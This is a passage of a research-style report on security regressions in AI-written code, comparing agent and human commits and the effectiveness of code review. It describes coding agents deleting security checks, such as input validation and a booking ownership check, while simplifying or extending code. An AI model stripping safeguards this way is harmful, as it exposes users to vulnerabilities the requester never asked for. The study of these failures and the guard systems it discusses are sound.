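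Regressions are hard to count because one security rule can apply to several items in a file. For example, a file may describe two encrypted storage areas, only one of which is still encrypted after a revision. The researchers' loose count includes this as a regression, but their strict count does not, because it requires a rule to go from passing everywhere to failing everywhere. Regressions occurred in 24.8% of revisions by the loose count and 5.2% by the strict count. When both models had security documentation to draw on, Mistral Large regressed in 33% to 41% of runs and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2% to 5% by the loose count. By the strict count, neither model regressed in any of these runs.

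The strict count misses a revision that leaves nine of ten storage areas unencrypted. The loose count can record a regression when nothing has changed, if one area passes and another fails both before and after the revision. The true rate is probably between the two, and replaying an attack against each version would settle individual cases better than either count.

The Terraform loop was still useful overall. The average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% to 83.4% over four rounds and slipped to 82.6% in the fifth, although the files that passed everything had dropped out by then. Earlier Terraform studies reported the score of the best version so far in each chain, which can never fall, so their results could not show regressions. Over a third of the loose-count regressions later disappeared, usually in the next round. Someone who reviews only the last version would miss those regressions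 and would not know that the model kept breaking and repairing the same permission rules.

Other evidence gives reason to be cautious about scanner-guided gains. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared ten techniques for improving generated code on four models, giving each technique the same number of model calls. Feeding a code analyser's warnings back to the model beat generating several fresh versions and keeping the best, but only by the analyser's own count. For all four models, a language model judge rated the code revised from warnings lower than the best fresh version. In a larger comparison of published techniques, those aimed at security reduced scanner findings far more often than they increased the share of programs that were both working and secure.

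### How security gets lost

The simplest way a revision can weaken security is by removing a check. In one *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* case, a request to simplify some database code led the model to delete the `validate_user_input` function. Semgrep and CodeQL didn't flag the change because the code still used parameterised queries, which keep a user's input separate from the database command. In another case, a request for an administrator shortcut led the model to add a way around the permission checks. Shukla and colleagues describe a memory function that lost its bounds check in the first round because the prompt asked for speed. In a database example, the model responded to a vague request to improve the code by removing the parameterised queries in round two, and by round four the program was building queries by joining strings together.

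These changes resemble the booking commit that let club members cancel each other's seats. The request favors shorter or faster code, the check contributes nothing to ordinary use, and no test fails when it is removed. But a model may also drop a check incidentally while rewriting the code around it. Among Agyekum and Santos's strict regressions, 68% came with a change to the file's structure, and only 8% were plain deletions of a security setting. Their automatic classifier gave structural changes priority, so a setting deleted during a restructuring counts in the larger group.

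Models also lose track of requirements when the work comes in stages. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) turned 792 single programming requests into conversations of three requests with the same end goal, so that the same tests, including tests that attack the program, could be run on both. The user adds features in steps in one kind of conversation, changes the request in another, and asks for the code to be reorganised in the third. The results for GPT-5 were as follows.

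| | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Insecure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 51.4% | 10.9% | 17% |
| Features added in steps | 34.9% | 11.9% | 25% |
| Request changed | 40.0% | 14.1% | 26% |
| Code reorganised | 44.3% | 10.5% | 19% |

Most of the drop comes from programs that no longer worked, but the working programs were also more likely to be insecure. Rawal and colleagues found that the length of the conversation alone could not explain the decline. For the features row, the researchers joined the code from all three answers before testing it, which may have broken some programs that would have worked separately.

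Orlanski and colleagues give another measure of forgotten requirements in SlopCodeBench, where agents extend their own programs over several steps without seeing the tests. In the original evaluation, the best agent, running GPT-5.5, passed all the new tests at 28.1% of steps, but it also passed every test from earlier steps at only 14.8%. So in nearly half of the steps where it met the new requirements, the program failed an old one. Some of these failures were carried over from earlier steps, and the agent introduced others while making the new changes.

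The third suspected mechanism is growing complexity. Orlanski and colleagues measure it with cyclomatic complexity, $\mathrm{CC}$, which counts the independent paths through a function. They give each function $f$ a weight that also depends on its number of lines, $L$:

$$m(f) = \mathrm{CC}(f)\sqrt{L(f)}.$$

Erosion here is the share of a program's total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, if one 100-line function with a complexity of 16 weighs 160, and ten 4-line functions with a complexity of 2 weigh 40 in total, erosion is 80%. Over the course of a problem, the complexity of the worst function rose from 27.5 to 69 on average. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 because the agent kept adding branches for new options and never moved the repeated code into its own function.

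Checks may be easier to break in code like this, but the evidence is mixed. In Shukla and colleagues' experiment, each 10% rise in complexity came with 14.3% more vulnerabilities on average. In a separate analysis, complexity still predicted the number of vulnerabilities after the researchers adjusted for the prompt and the round, but they did not adjust for the amount of code. Agyekum and Santos found that revisions with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for other revisions. Yet in the *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* data, the amount of change was almost unrelated to whether a chain got worse, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.16 within each kind of prompt. Data on whole chains may obscure a relationship, because a chain can contain one bad revision and nine large but harmless ones.

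Telling the model to write cleaner code helps only partly. When Orlanski and colleagues gave models a list of bad habits to avoid, erosion was 34% to 58% lower, depending on the model. In most cases the code started out better but still got worse from step to step. In the accounting model, the instruction lowered the starting value more than it changed the rates.

### Constraints that the model cannot skip

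A model may remove a security check even when the prompt says to keep it. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* proposes automatic controls that can reject such a revision. Before each round, the system searches the current code for parts that matter to security and records them as "anchors". It looks for function names that begin with words such as "validate" or "auth", and for known patterns such as an error raised when a user lacks permission. It also traces the path from user input to sensitive operations, such as opening a file, and marks functions that appear to guard that path.

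The model then writes a revision, which has to pass four gates:

1. The program's tests still pass.
2. The scanner finds no more critical or high-severity vulnerabilities than before, and the overall risk per line does not rise beyond a small tolerance.
3. The revision adds and deletes no more lines than a fixed budget allows.
4. The important anchors are still in the code.

If a revision fails, the model gets an explanation and tries again. After too many failures, the system keeps the previous version and moves on. It also stores lessons from failed attempts for later rounds. If there is good reason to reorganise protected code, the model can request to move an anchor, and the system checks that the new version offers the same protection.

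The researchers compared this system with simpler defences on GPT-5-Nano. Since a scanner can miss a deleted check, they had Claude Opus 4.5 review the first and last version of each program and counted the chains in which it found more security problems in the last version.

| Defence | Chains with more hidden security problems |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| Security advice in the prompt | 10.4% |
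| Scanner must find nothing new | 20.8% |
| Tests must pass | 22.9% |
| Both scanner and tests | 12.5% |
| Full system | 2.1% |

The fall to 2.1% is more fairly measured from 12.5%, the rate with no defence, than from the 20.8% the researchers emphasise. They also argue that a scanner gate makes hidden problems worse, perhaps because the model attempts bolder changes once it has passed the scan. That may be true, but the difference is between 12 chains out of 96 without the gate and 20 with it, which could plausibly be chance. The fall from 12 chains to 2 is less likely to be chance, but it depends on the judgement of one language model, and the chains all come from the same 24 programs.

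The system scores perfectly on its scanner measure because it is designed to reject any revision that would raise the scanner's count. A system that rejected every revision would score just as well. The full system completed only 77% of the requested revisions, compared with 66% without the stored lessons.

Anchors also protect only what the system recognises. The automatic search could easily miss the club's ownership check, `if (booking.owner != user) return;`, because it has no telltale name and raises no error, and `remove(booking)` is not an obviously sensitive operation like running a database command. A person could add a rule that only the owner may cancel a booking, or a test in which Ben tries to cancel Ana's seat. Either would have blocked the agent's August commit, but only if somebody had thought to add it beforehand.

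### Longer chains and current models

Both of the main results on degradation come from experiments with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The five models in the Reflexion study date from 2023 and 2024, and Agyekum and Santos chose their models in December 2024. GPT-5-Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 also have successors. The rates from these experiments shouldn't be applied to the agents that companies use in late 2026.

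Newer models are better at keeping existing code working. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on maintaining real Python projects for up to 20 rounds. In each round, one agent read the failing tests and wrote a short list of requirements, and a second agent changed the code to meet them. Each company's newer models always scored higher than its older ones, and the gains were larger among models released in 2026. But most models completed fewer than a quarter of the projects without breaking a previously passing test, and only two models, both Claude Opus, completed more than half.

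The same researchers report that regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, which is hardly more than chance would produce. Later regressions may also have done less damage, but the evidence for that is just as weak. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) found a larger effect of long task chains in 12 leading models. Their scores fell from over 80% on isolated tasks to 38% when each task built on the agent's earlier work, including its errors.

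Models have improved less at structuring code than at making it work. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for SlopCodeBench, GPT-6 Astra passed all tests at 16.3% of steps and Claude Opus 5.5 at 14.3%. GPT-6 Astra's erosion score was 0.56 at its highest effort setting and 0.70 at a medium one, and Opus 5.5 also scored 0.70. In the original study, human repositories averaged 0.34 and the older agents averaged 0.68. If the leaderboard uses the same formula, recent models concentrate complexity in a few large functions much as their predecessors did.

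None of these benchmarks measures vulnerabilities. Their tests cover specified behaviour, and a security check with no test could fare better or worse. Kadam measured security on 13 current models and found that it rose with general capability. Yet on SusVibes, a set of tasks from real repositories, leading agents wrote working but insecure code about four times in ten. These results come from single tasks, so they roughly indicate how often new code is insecure, but not how many old flaws a later revision would remove.

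No published experiment appears to track vulnerabilities across revisions with the models of late 2026, but some of the material for one already exists. According to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026), the public release of SWE-CI now has 226 tasks, and the recorded agent runs include the code after every round. Researchers could run attacks against those versions to estimate $r$ and $i$ for the models that produced them, without rerunning the agents.

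## How to compare model and human commits in real repositories

Researchers compare agent and human commits in public repositories to learn how models' commits turn out in projects that people use, which experiments that track a program over ten revisions don't show. The most closely matched comparison of defects so far found that agents' changes caused them about as often as people's did. Other studies found that developers repair or rewrite agents' code sooner than people's code. No matched comparison of vulnerabilities seems to exist yet. A mistake at any step of a comparison can make agents look safer or more dangerous than they are.

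### Finding the agents' commits

Every commit in a version history lists an author, but that person may not have written the code. If a coding agent commits a change titled "Simplify booking code" under Ana's name, it looks like her work unless the commit message mentions the tool.

For *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace left by AI coding agents, then checked samples of the matches by hand. The table gives the share of sampled matches that were correct.

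| Trace | Example | To late 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | OpenHands's bot is the author | 100% | 100% |
| Signature in the commit message | "Co-authored-by: Claude" | 75% | 91% |
| Tag on the author's name | "(aider)", for the coding tool Aider | 79% | 87% |
| Settings file in the project | `CLAUDE.md` | Not checked | 92% |

A correct match on a settings file means only that the file was genuine, which shows that somebody set up the agent but not which commits the agent wrote.

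An agent's own account is the most reliable trace of its commits, but it can miss nearly all of them. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) found 850,157 Claude Code commits up to late 2025, of which only 28,154, or 3.3%, were identified by the agent's account. Most of the others were identified by a signature in the commit message. If a quarter of those signature matches were false, the account's share would rise to about 4.4%. Both methods also missed some commits because, as the paper points out, developers can switch the signature off.

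Searching only pull requests or only commits can miss almost all of an agent's work, depending on how that work enters the project. AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests, contains 814,522 from Codex and 5,137 from Claude Code, but the commit history contains 843 commits from Codex and 850,157 from Claude Code. Projects often squash Codex's pull requests when merging them, which removes the agent's name from the history.

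Whether a study samples commits or pull requests also affects what kind of work it covers. For the agent Devin, new features made up 45% of pull requests but only 21% of direct commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of pull requests and 46% of direct commits. If fixes and features differ in risk, a study of commits and a study of pull requests could reach different conclusions about the same agent.

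People wrote some of the code that researchers attribute to agents. For *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab audited 325 merged pull requests attributed to agents in the AIDev dataset. The agent made all the substantive code changes in 67% of them. In 22% both the agent and a person made some, in 6% a person made them all, and the rest were unclear. A search by author name can also return commits by people named Claude.

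Undetected AI help in the human group is harder to remove. Khosravani and Mockus found settings files for GitHub's Copilot in 92,276 projects, but traces of Copilot in fewer than 0.5% of commits. Many supposedly human commits may therefore contain AI-written code, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. An analyst could use human commits from before coding agents existed, but those are years older, so people have had far longer to find their defects.

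### Choosing the human commits

Agents and people tend to work on different projects. Popescu and colleagues sampled about 110,000 pull requests from June to August 2025. About 75% of Codex's pull requests were in repositories with no stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, compared with 41% of people's. Few users report bugs in an unpopular project, so a comparison across all of GitHub could find fewer defects in Codex's code even if that code were no better than people's.

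The usual remedy is to match each agent commit with human commits from the same repository, made at about the same time and for a similar task. Both then have the same users and are subject to the same bug-recording practices. However, matching excludes much of the data. When Rahman and colleagues grouped pull requests by repository and month of merging, only 128 of the 657 groups contained both agent and human work.

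Studies disagree about whether agents or people make larger changes, so an analyst has to measure change size in their own sample. In Popescu and colleagues' sample, the median Claude Code pull request changed 376 lines, while the median human pull request changed about 60. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), people's pull requests were larger than agents'.

Commit size can also distort the outcome measure. Popescu and colleagues counted the commits whose added lines all survived unchanged. If each line had an independent 99.5% chance of surviving, 74% of commits that add 60 lines would survive intact, but only 15% of those that add 376 lines. Real lines do not change independently, but larger commits will still look less stable by this measure.

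Adjusting for the size of a change is not always right. Suppose a person adds a feature in 50 lines and an agent needs 100, with the same number of defects per line. Comparing changes of equal length would show no difference, but the agent's version of the feature would contain twice as many defects. A reviewer reading a 100-line diff needs to know the defects per line, while someone deciding who should do the work needs to know the defects per finished task.

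The number of commits is a poor basis for comparing models with people, because an agent's pull request may enter the history as one squashed commit while a person's may enter as ten. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, the number of commits was the largest practical difference between agents' and people's pull requests. Comparing whole pull requests or following individual lines is safer.

### Tracing the fixes

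Khosravani and Mockus looked at bug fixes made by people and asked who had made the previous commit to the same file. They then calculated

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of human fixes that follow an agent's commit}}{\text{agent's share of all commits in the project}}.$$

Chance would produce a ratio of 1. The table shows this ratio for three agents, with two other measures from the same study.

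| | Claude Code | OpenHands | Aider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing ratio | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Commits later reverted, agent | 1.1% | 1.38% | 0.17% |
| Commits later reverted, people | 1.6% | 1.03% | 0.90% |
| Commits with bug-fix keywords, agent | 55.4% | 48.2% | 37.6% |
| Commits with bug-fix keywords, people | 41.8% | 35.9% | 30.0% |

Claude Code's commits came just before human fixes a third as often as chance would predict. But this count leaves out defects that agents repaired, and agents make many repairs. Research cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that more than half of the references from one agent's pull request to another's were for corrections.

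Suppose that after a project adopts an agent, people and the agent make 500 commits each, and 120 of each group's commits cause a defect. The agent repairs 80 of its own defects, and people repair the other 160. Of the 160 fixes made by people, 40 (25%) concern the agent's defects, although the agent made half the commits. The ratio of the agent's share of these fixes to its share of commits is therefore 0.5, even though both groups cause defects at the same rate.

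The ratio falls further if the count includes the project's earlier history. Suppose people had made 1,000 commits before the project adopted the agent, and had caused and repaired 240 defects. The agent now accounts for 25% of all commits, but only 40 of 400 human fixes (10%) repair its defects, so the ratio is 0.4, close to the published figures for Claude Code and OpenHands.

Khosravani and Mockus checked their file-based shortcut against line-by-line SZZ on 357 cases. In 99% of them, the two methods agreed on whether an agent or a person was responsible. Chance could explain most of that agreement, because each method attributed only 1% or 2% of cases to an agent. Two unrelated methods with those rates would agree about 97% of the time.

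The data is also missing between 15% and 46% of the commits made after agents arrived, so the commit recorded before a given one is often not its actual predecessor. The researchers call the ratios their weakest evidence on code quality. There is no sign in the ratios that agents cause more defects, but we can't conclude from them that agents cause fewer.

SZZ can introduce another bias if an analyst configures it never to blame bug-fix commits. In the projects that use Claude Code, this would exempt 55.4% of the agent's commits but only 41.8% of people's. If all commits were equally risky, the agent's defect rate would appear 23% lower than people's, because SZZ could blame only 44.6% of the agent's commits, compared with 58.2% of people's. The setting would also hide fixes that introduce bugs, which are much of what a study of repeated edits needs to measure. An analyst can avoid the problem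 by letting SZZ blame fixes, or by comparing agents' fixes only with human fixes.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh made a better-matched comparison in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*. They divided the time each Python repository had used agents into four equal periods. From each period they took equal numbers of merged agent and human pull requests, 2,275 of each in total, and used SZZ to find those that caused a bug.

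Agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to cause bugs in all four periods, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last ($p = 0.021$), and even then it was very small. The researchers did not match pull requests by size. Overall, agents' and people's pull requests changed similar numbers of lines, although Claude Code's were larger than people's and Copilot's were smaller.

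SZZ's errors could hide a real difference between agents and people. The study used the PyDriller version, which had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67 in Rosa and colleagues' tests. If 4% of one group's pull requests caused a bug and 8% of the other's did, and false alarms were equally common in both groups, SZZ would flag about 9% and 12%. An average period had about 570 pull requests from each group, so a test on one period would usually miss this difference. The study makes it unlikely that agents caused far more bugs than people in these projects, but a moderate difference in either direction remains possible.

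### Allowing for follow-up time

Suppose that, each month, people discover a fault in 1% of the commits that still look clean. After $t$ months, the share known to be faulty is

$$1 - 0.99^t.$$

That is 21.4% for two-year-old human commits and 5.9% for six-month-old agent commits, although the two groups are equally faulty.

One remedy is to count only the faults found within a fixed time after each commit. With a six-month limit, the rate is 5.9% for both groups. This method is easy to explain and to apply correctly, but it ignores everything people learn after the limit. That is a serious drawback for vulnerabilities, because many stay hidden for years.

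Another remedy is to divide the number of faults by the total time under observation:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{faults found}}{\text{months each commit was watched before its fault appeared, or until the data ends}}$$

This gives about 214 faults in 21,430 commit-months for 1,000 human commits over 24 months, and about 59 faults in 5,850 commit-months for 1,000 agent commits over six months. Both rates are 1% a month. The method assumes that a commit's chance of being found faulty doesn't change with its age or from one year to the next. Better bug-finding tools would break that assumption, so matching commits by date is still worthwhile.

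Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' main comparison gives people similar time to find bugs in agent and human pull requests, because both sets come from the same periods. They also found that agents' bug-causing share fell between the second period and the third, and they suggest that reviewers had gained experience or that the models had improved. But their data ended on 20 November 2025, so people had less time to find bugs in the later pull requests, which alone could produce a fall.

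Survival analysis, a statistical method for the time until an event, can allow for age, size and project together. Rahman and colleagues used it to follow 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests until somebody changed or deleted them, or until the end of 2025. Their model is

$$h_r(t) = h_{0,r}(t)\,\exp\big(\beta_1 a + \beta_2\log(1+\ell) + \beta_3\log(1+n)\big).$$

Here $h_r(t)$ is the rate at which lines not yet changed in repository $r$ are changed $t$ days after merging. The variable $a$ is 1 for agents' code and 0 for people's, while $\ell$ and $n$ are the numbers of lines added and source files changed by the pull request. Each repository has its own baseline, $h_{0,r}(t)$, so the model compares agents only with people on the same project. The hazard ratio is $e^{\beta_1}$, and a value below 1 means that agents' lines last longer.

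The hazard ratio was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.93. It barely changed when the researchers removed the pull requests that their audit had found to be human work. But the result depends on giving every pull request equal weight. When every line had equal weight instead, the ratio was 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20), so there may have been no difference. A few huge pull requests dominate the line-by-line count, and one of them contains 42% of all Devin's lines.

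Code that nobody wrote by hand can distort the comparison even more. Projects often store automatically generated files and copies of outside libraries, and replace them in bulk. When these files were included and every line counted equally, 50% of lines in people's code were changed, compared with 23% in agents' code. Without these files, the figures were 30% and 23%.

Agents' and people's lines changed at the same rate for the first two weeks, but after 90 days the hazard ratio was 0.65. A three-week study and a six-month study can therefore reach different results and both be correct. Merge dates may explain part of the later gap, because people had merged their pull requests about two months earlier than most of the agents had. For the four agents other than Devin, the ratio was 0.96 when the researchers compared only code merged in the same repository and month, though that estimate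 is imprecise.

### Repairs, rewrites and reverts

Rahman and colleagues sorted the later commits by purpose to separate repairs from other changes. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code and 32.5% of those that changed people's code, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Who Finishes the Job?* reports that an earlier version of Rahman and colleagues' paper had found that changes to agents' code leaned towards corrections.

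The revised paper also shows that keyword searches can easily mislead. A search for "auth", meant to find security work, also matches "Co-authored-by", a line agents add to their commit messages. When partial matches like this were counted, tests and security work seemed to account for 30% of the changes to agents' code and 19% of the changes to people's code. Matching only whole words reduced those shares to 3.9% and 3.5%.

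Some studies find that agents' code needs more repairs. According to *Will It Survive?*, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 3.68% of agents' pull requests needed a follow-up fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of people's. The fixed window gives both groups the same follow-up time. The gap is only 1.3 percentage points, but agents' pull requests needed early fixes more than one and a half times as often. Xia and Miller, also cited there, found that agents' lines lasted about as long as people's but received more corrective work.

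These results don't necessarily conflict with Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' finding. Fixes made within a month are mostly for defects that someone notices quickly, and SZZ catches only some of those. An agent's change may also get more attention just after merging, so that its bugs are found sooner even if it doesn't have more of them.

Popescu and colleagues found that agents' code was less stable than people's in its first three weeks. They followed 1,560 commits from each agent and the same number from people. Nearly half of the human commits still had all their added lines after three days, and every agent had a lower share. The differences were small, and they balanced their samples by popularity instead of comparing commits within the same repository. Pull request size can't fully explain the difference, because Codex's pull requests were about as large as people's and its code still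 survived intact less often.

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that names introduced by agents, such as function names, disappeared after a median of 3 days, compared with 34 days for names introduced by people. If this median covers only names that have already disappeared, it depends on how long the code was followed. A name introduced ten days ago cannot yet have lasted 34 days, so names in newer code will seem to disappear faster. The gap was much smaller in the share of names that changed or disappeared, which was 7.33% for agents and 4.10% for people.

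Reverts look like a clearer sign of failure, since somebody has undone the change. Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Code Doesn't Stick*, examined 33,580 agent pull requests and found that 2.66% contained a reverting commit. The share ranged from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot. These figures don't measure how many merged changes later failed, because a revert inside a pull request may undo a mistake before it is merged. Copilot's pull requests also contain many more commits than Codex's, which gives them more chances to include a revert.

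The reasons for reverts are more useful than the revert rate. Oukay and colleagues read 500 reverting commits and attributed 22% to unintended side effects or needless complexity, and another 22% to code that did not work correctly. A change with unintended side effects can fulfil the request exactly and still break something else, as the club's agent did when it tidied the booking code. The study gives no figures for people, so it can't show whether agents make this mistake more often than people do.

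### From bugs to vulnerabilities

Human and agent commits can have the same bug rate but differ in security. Suppose people's commits cause 980 ordinary bugs and 20 vulnerabilities, and the same number of agent commits causes 882 bugs and 60 vulnerabilities. A study that traces every fix would find about 6% fewer defects from agent commits, even though they introduced three times as many vulnerabilities.

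Security scanners can look for vulnerabilities directly, without waiting for somebody to notice a flaw and report it. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran scanners on the code before and after 302,579 commits with traces of AI tools. They counted a problem as introduced by a commit if its warning appeared only afterwards, on a line that the commit had changed.

The researchers found 484,366 new problems, of which 89% concerned untidy or hard-to-maintain code. Another 22,687 were security warnings, which came from 1.7% of the commits. The most common, with 8,677 cases, was for a possible path traversal, the class of flaw that Chen introduced in April. AI commits introduced about 1.5 security problems for every one they removed. The researchers also checked a sample of all kinds of warning by hand and found that 86% were real problems.

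A real problem in this sense is not always a vulnerability. For example, passing text to the operating system's command line is dangerous only if an attacker can influence the text. Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the problems they could follow were still in the latest version of the code. The share was 21% for problems less than three months old and 23% for those more than nine months old, so most of the problems that disappeared probably did so early.

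The study has no human comparison group. Any growing program gains code faster than it loses it, so human commits might also introduce more security problems than they remove. Running the same scanners on matched human commits would show whether they do, and the results could also be reported per added line.

Public trackers such as Vibe Security Radar start from published vulnerabilities. Vibe Security Radar's monthly count rose almost sixfold between January and March 2026, but growing use of AI tools would raise the count even if the code they produce were no less safe than before. Khosravani and Mockus found that in projects with at least one detectable AI commit, the AI share of commits rose about fourfold, from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. Greater use could therefore explain much of the increase in the count, though the periods don't match exactly and many of the vulnerabilities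 published in March must have entered the code earlier.

The tracker's counts are best read as a minimum, because they leave out commits with no trace of an AI tool and vulnerabilities that nobody has published. They also cannot show whether AI or human commits are safer without the number of AI commits that could have introduced a vulnerability and the same figures for human commits.

Comparing vulnerability rates directly would require many commits, because vulnerabilities are rare. If people introduced a vulnerability in 0.1% of commits and agents in 0.2%, a study would need about 23,500 commits from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if every vulnerability could be traced to the commit that introduced it. With 2,275 commits from each group, a study would find, on average, about two vulnerabilities from people and five from agents.

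It is more efficient to work backwards from known vulnerabilities. For each commit that introduced one, the analyst picks several other commits of similar size from the same repository and month, then compares how often an agent was the author. Suppose agents wrote 30 of 100 vulnerability-introducing commits and 80 of 400 comparison commits. The odds ratio is

$$\frac{30/70}{80/320} \approx 1.7.$$

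Since vulnerabilities are rare, this means agent commits were about 1.7 times as likely to introduce one. With these numbers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.05 to 2.8. The design also accounts for follow-up time, because each commit and its comparisons have been in the code equally long.

If security researchers search agents' code more closely than people's, they will find a larger share of its vulnerabilities, which biases the comparison against agents. Analysts can reduce this bias by counting only vulnerabilities found in searches that covered a whole repository, regardless of who wrote the code.

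## What human reviewers catch and miss

Many of the vulnerabilities that researchers trace had passed human review. In experiments with short changes, 3% to 65% of reviewers, depending on the flaw, noticed a planted vulnerability when nobody had mentioned security. Asking reviewers to look for security problems raised the share to about half. In real projects, reviewers seem to have the most trouble with flaws that depend on code outside the diff. The popular advice to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time comes from a software vendor's study that did not measure what reviewers missed.

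### Three different measures

An experiment gives a detection rate. The researchers plant a flaw in a change and count the reviewers who report it. A project's records can give an escape rate, where an escape is a vulnerability that gets through review and into the program. If reviewers catch $C$ vulnerabilities and $E$ escape, then

$$\text{escape rate} = \frac{E}{C+E}.$$

Other studies compare parts of a program that got more or less review, and count the defects that turned up there later.

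A team can have a higher escape rate (the share of vulnerabilities its reviewers miss) than another team and still release fewer vulnerabilities. Suppose one team writes 100 vulnerabilities in a year and its reviewers catch 80, while a more careful team writes 10 and its reviewers catch 2. The careful team's escape rate is 80%, compared with 20% for the other team, but it releases 8 vulnerabilities instead of 20.

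### Experiments with planted flaws

For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three types, and none of the developers found all seven.

Those developers knew they were looking for security problems. In everyday review, reviewers aren't told whether there is anything to find. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, came closer to that situation by asking 146 people to review a Java change of about 140 lines without mentioning security. For 80 of the reviewers, the change contained an SQL injection, a well-known flaw in which the program pastes a user's text into a database command, so the user can alter the command. The other 66 got a version that accepted a number without checking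 its range, so a user could gain something by entering a negative number.

Fifty-two of the 80 reviewers (65%) noticed the SQL injection, but only 14 of the 66 (21%) noticed the unchecked number. The researchers report a sevenfold difference in odds, which is a threefold difference in the share of reviewers. Both flaws come from trusting a user's input, and reviewers could find either from the code on the screen. But SQL injection follows a familiar pattern that textbooks teach, whereas to notice the unchecked number, a reviewer has to imagine somebody entering a negative value.

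Braz and colleagues then told the reviewers that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. This time 13 of the remaining 28 found the SQL injection and 7 of the remaining 52 found the unchecked number. The other 60 reviewers, or 41% of the total, never found their flaw. No group reread the code without a warning, so some of the gain could have come from reading it twice. But rereading alone probably did little, because the change also contained an ordinary bug that 76 people found on the first reading and nobody found on the second.

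In a second experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) randomly assigned 150 reviewers to four groups with different instructions. All of them read the same 160-line change, which let users register for a web service. When a database command failed, the program wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

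| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist made for this change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The eightfold increase in the abstract is also a ratio of odds, although the abstract calls it an increase in the probability of detection. Over both flaws, the three groups that knew about the security focus found 54% and the other group found 12%, so the informed groups' rate was about four and a half times the other group's. The 3% is one person out of 33, who worked at a bank that sends warnings about exactly this mistake. With so few people, the true rate could be as high as about 16%, which is still far below 46%.

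The checklists made no clear difference, even though the shorter one covered only points relevant to the change. They may still have helped a little. For the outdated method, the difference between 61% and 68% has a 95% confidence interval from 13 points worse to 28 points better. Some reviewers said the list made them go back and check the logging code, while others read it only after they had finished.

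A checklist also can't supply knowledge that a reviewer lacks. Uninstructed reviewers who missed MD5 most often said they didn't know enough about it. Of those who missed the logged password, more said they had been concentrating on something else. One reviewer wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment."

Edmundson and colleagues had warned that security review can be impractical because finding one vulnerability may take several reviewers. If reviewers noticed flaws independently, there would be about a 14% chance that at least one of five reviewers given no instructions would find the logged password. One reviewer asked to look for security problems would have a 46% chance, and two would have a 71% chance. The group figures are optimistic because reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same things.

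The experiments leave out much of what makes real review hard or easy. The reviewers did not know the project, would not have to work with the code later, and had everything they needed on one page. In the 2022 experiment, 357 of the 522 people who opened the study left before the end, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested. The detection rates also do not account for false alarms. Since the code change in the 2022 experiment contained no other deliberate defects, it is unknown whether the reviewers who looked for security problems would have overlooked more ordinary bugs.

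### What reviewers look for

Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked roughly 180 developers which issues they focus on during review. Only nine mentioned security, although 105 worked on software where security mattered. Once the researchers brought up security, 111 said they always considered it. The experiments suggest that the unprompted answers better reflect what developers do.

Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). Of the 873 programmers they surveyed, 44% said finding defects was their main reason for reviewing code. But when they sorted 570 review comments by subject, only 78 (14%) concerned defects, mostly small logic errors such as a wrong condition in an `if` statement, and five concerned security, while 29% suggested improvements such as clearer code or the removal of unused lines. In Chromium, the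 open-source browser behind Chrome, about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws, according to work cited by Braz and colleagues (2021).

These percentages do not measure how many defects reviewers catch. A reviewer who finds a change's only defect and also makes six remarks about style has missed nothing, yet only 14% of the comments are about defects. The low share of security comments could also mean that few changes had security flaws. Bacchelli and Bird's interviews are more informative about what reviewers miss. Some developers complained that their colleagues commented on formatting because it was easy, and one had often seen such reviewers miss security problems.

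The interviews also suggest why. Developers said understanding the change was the hardest part of review, and those surveyed said finding defects required more understanding than any other goal of review. Of the 873 programmers, 91% said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback. Bacchelli and Bird describe this feedback as deeper and more likely to identify subtle problems. These are developers' opinions of their own work, so they don't establish that reviewers who know the files catch more vulnerabilities.

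### Which vulnerabilities escape

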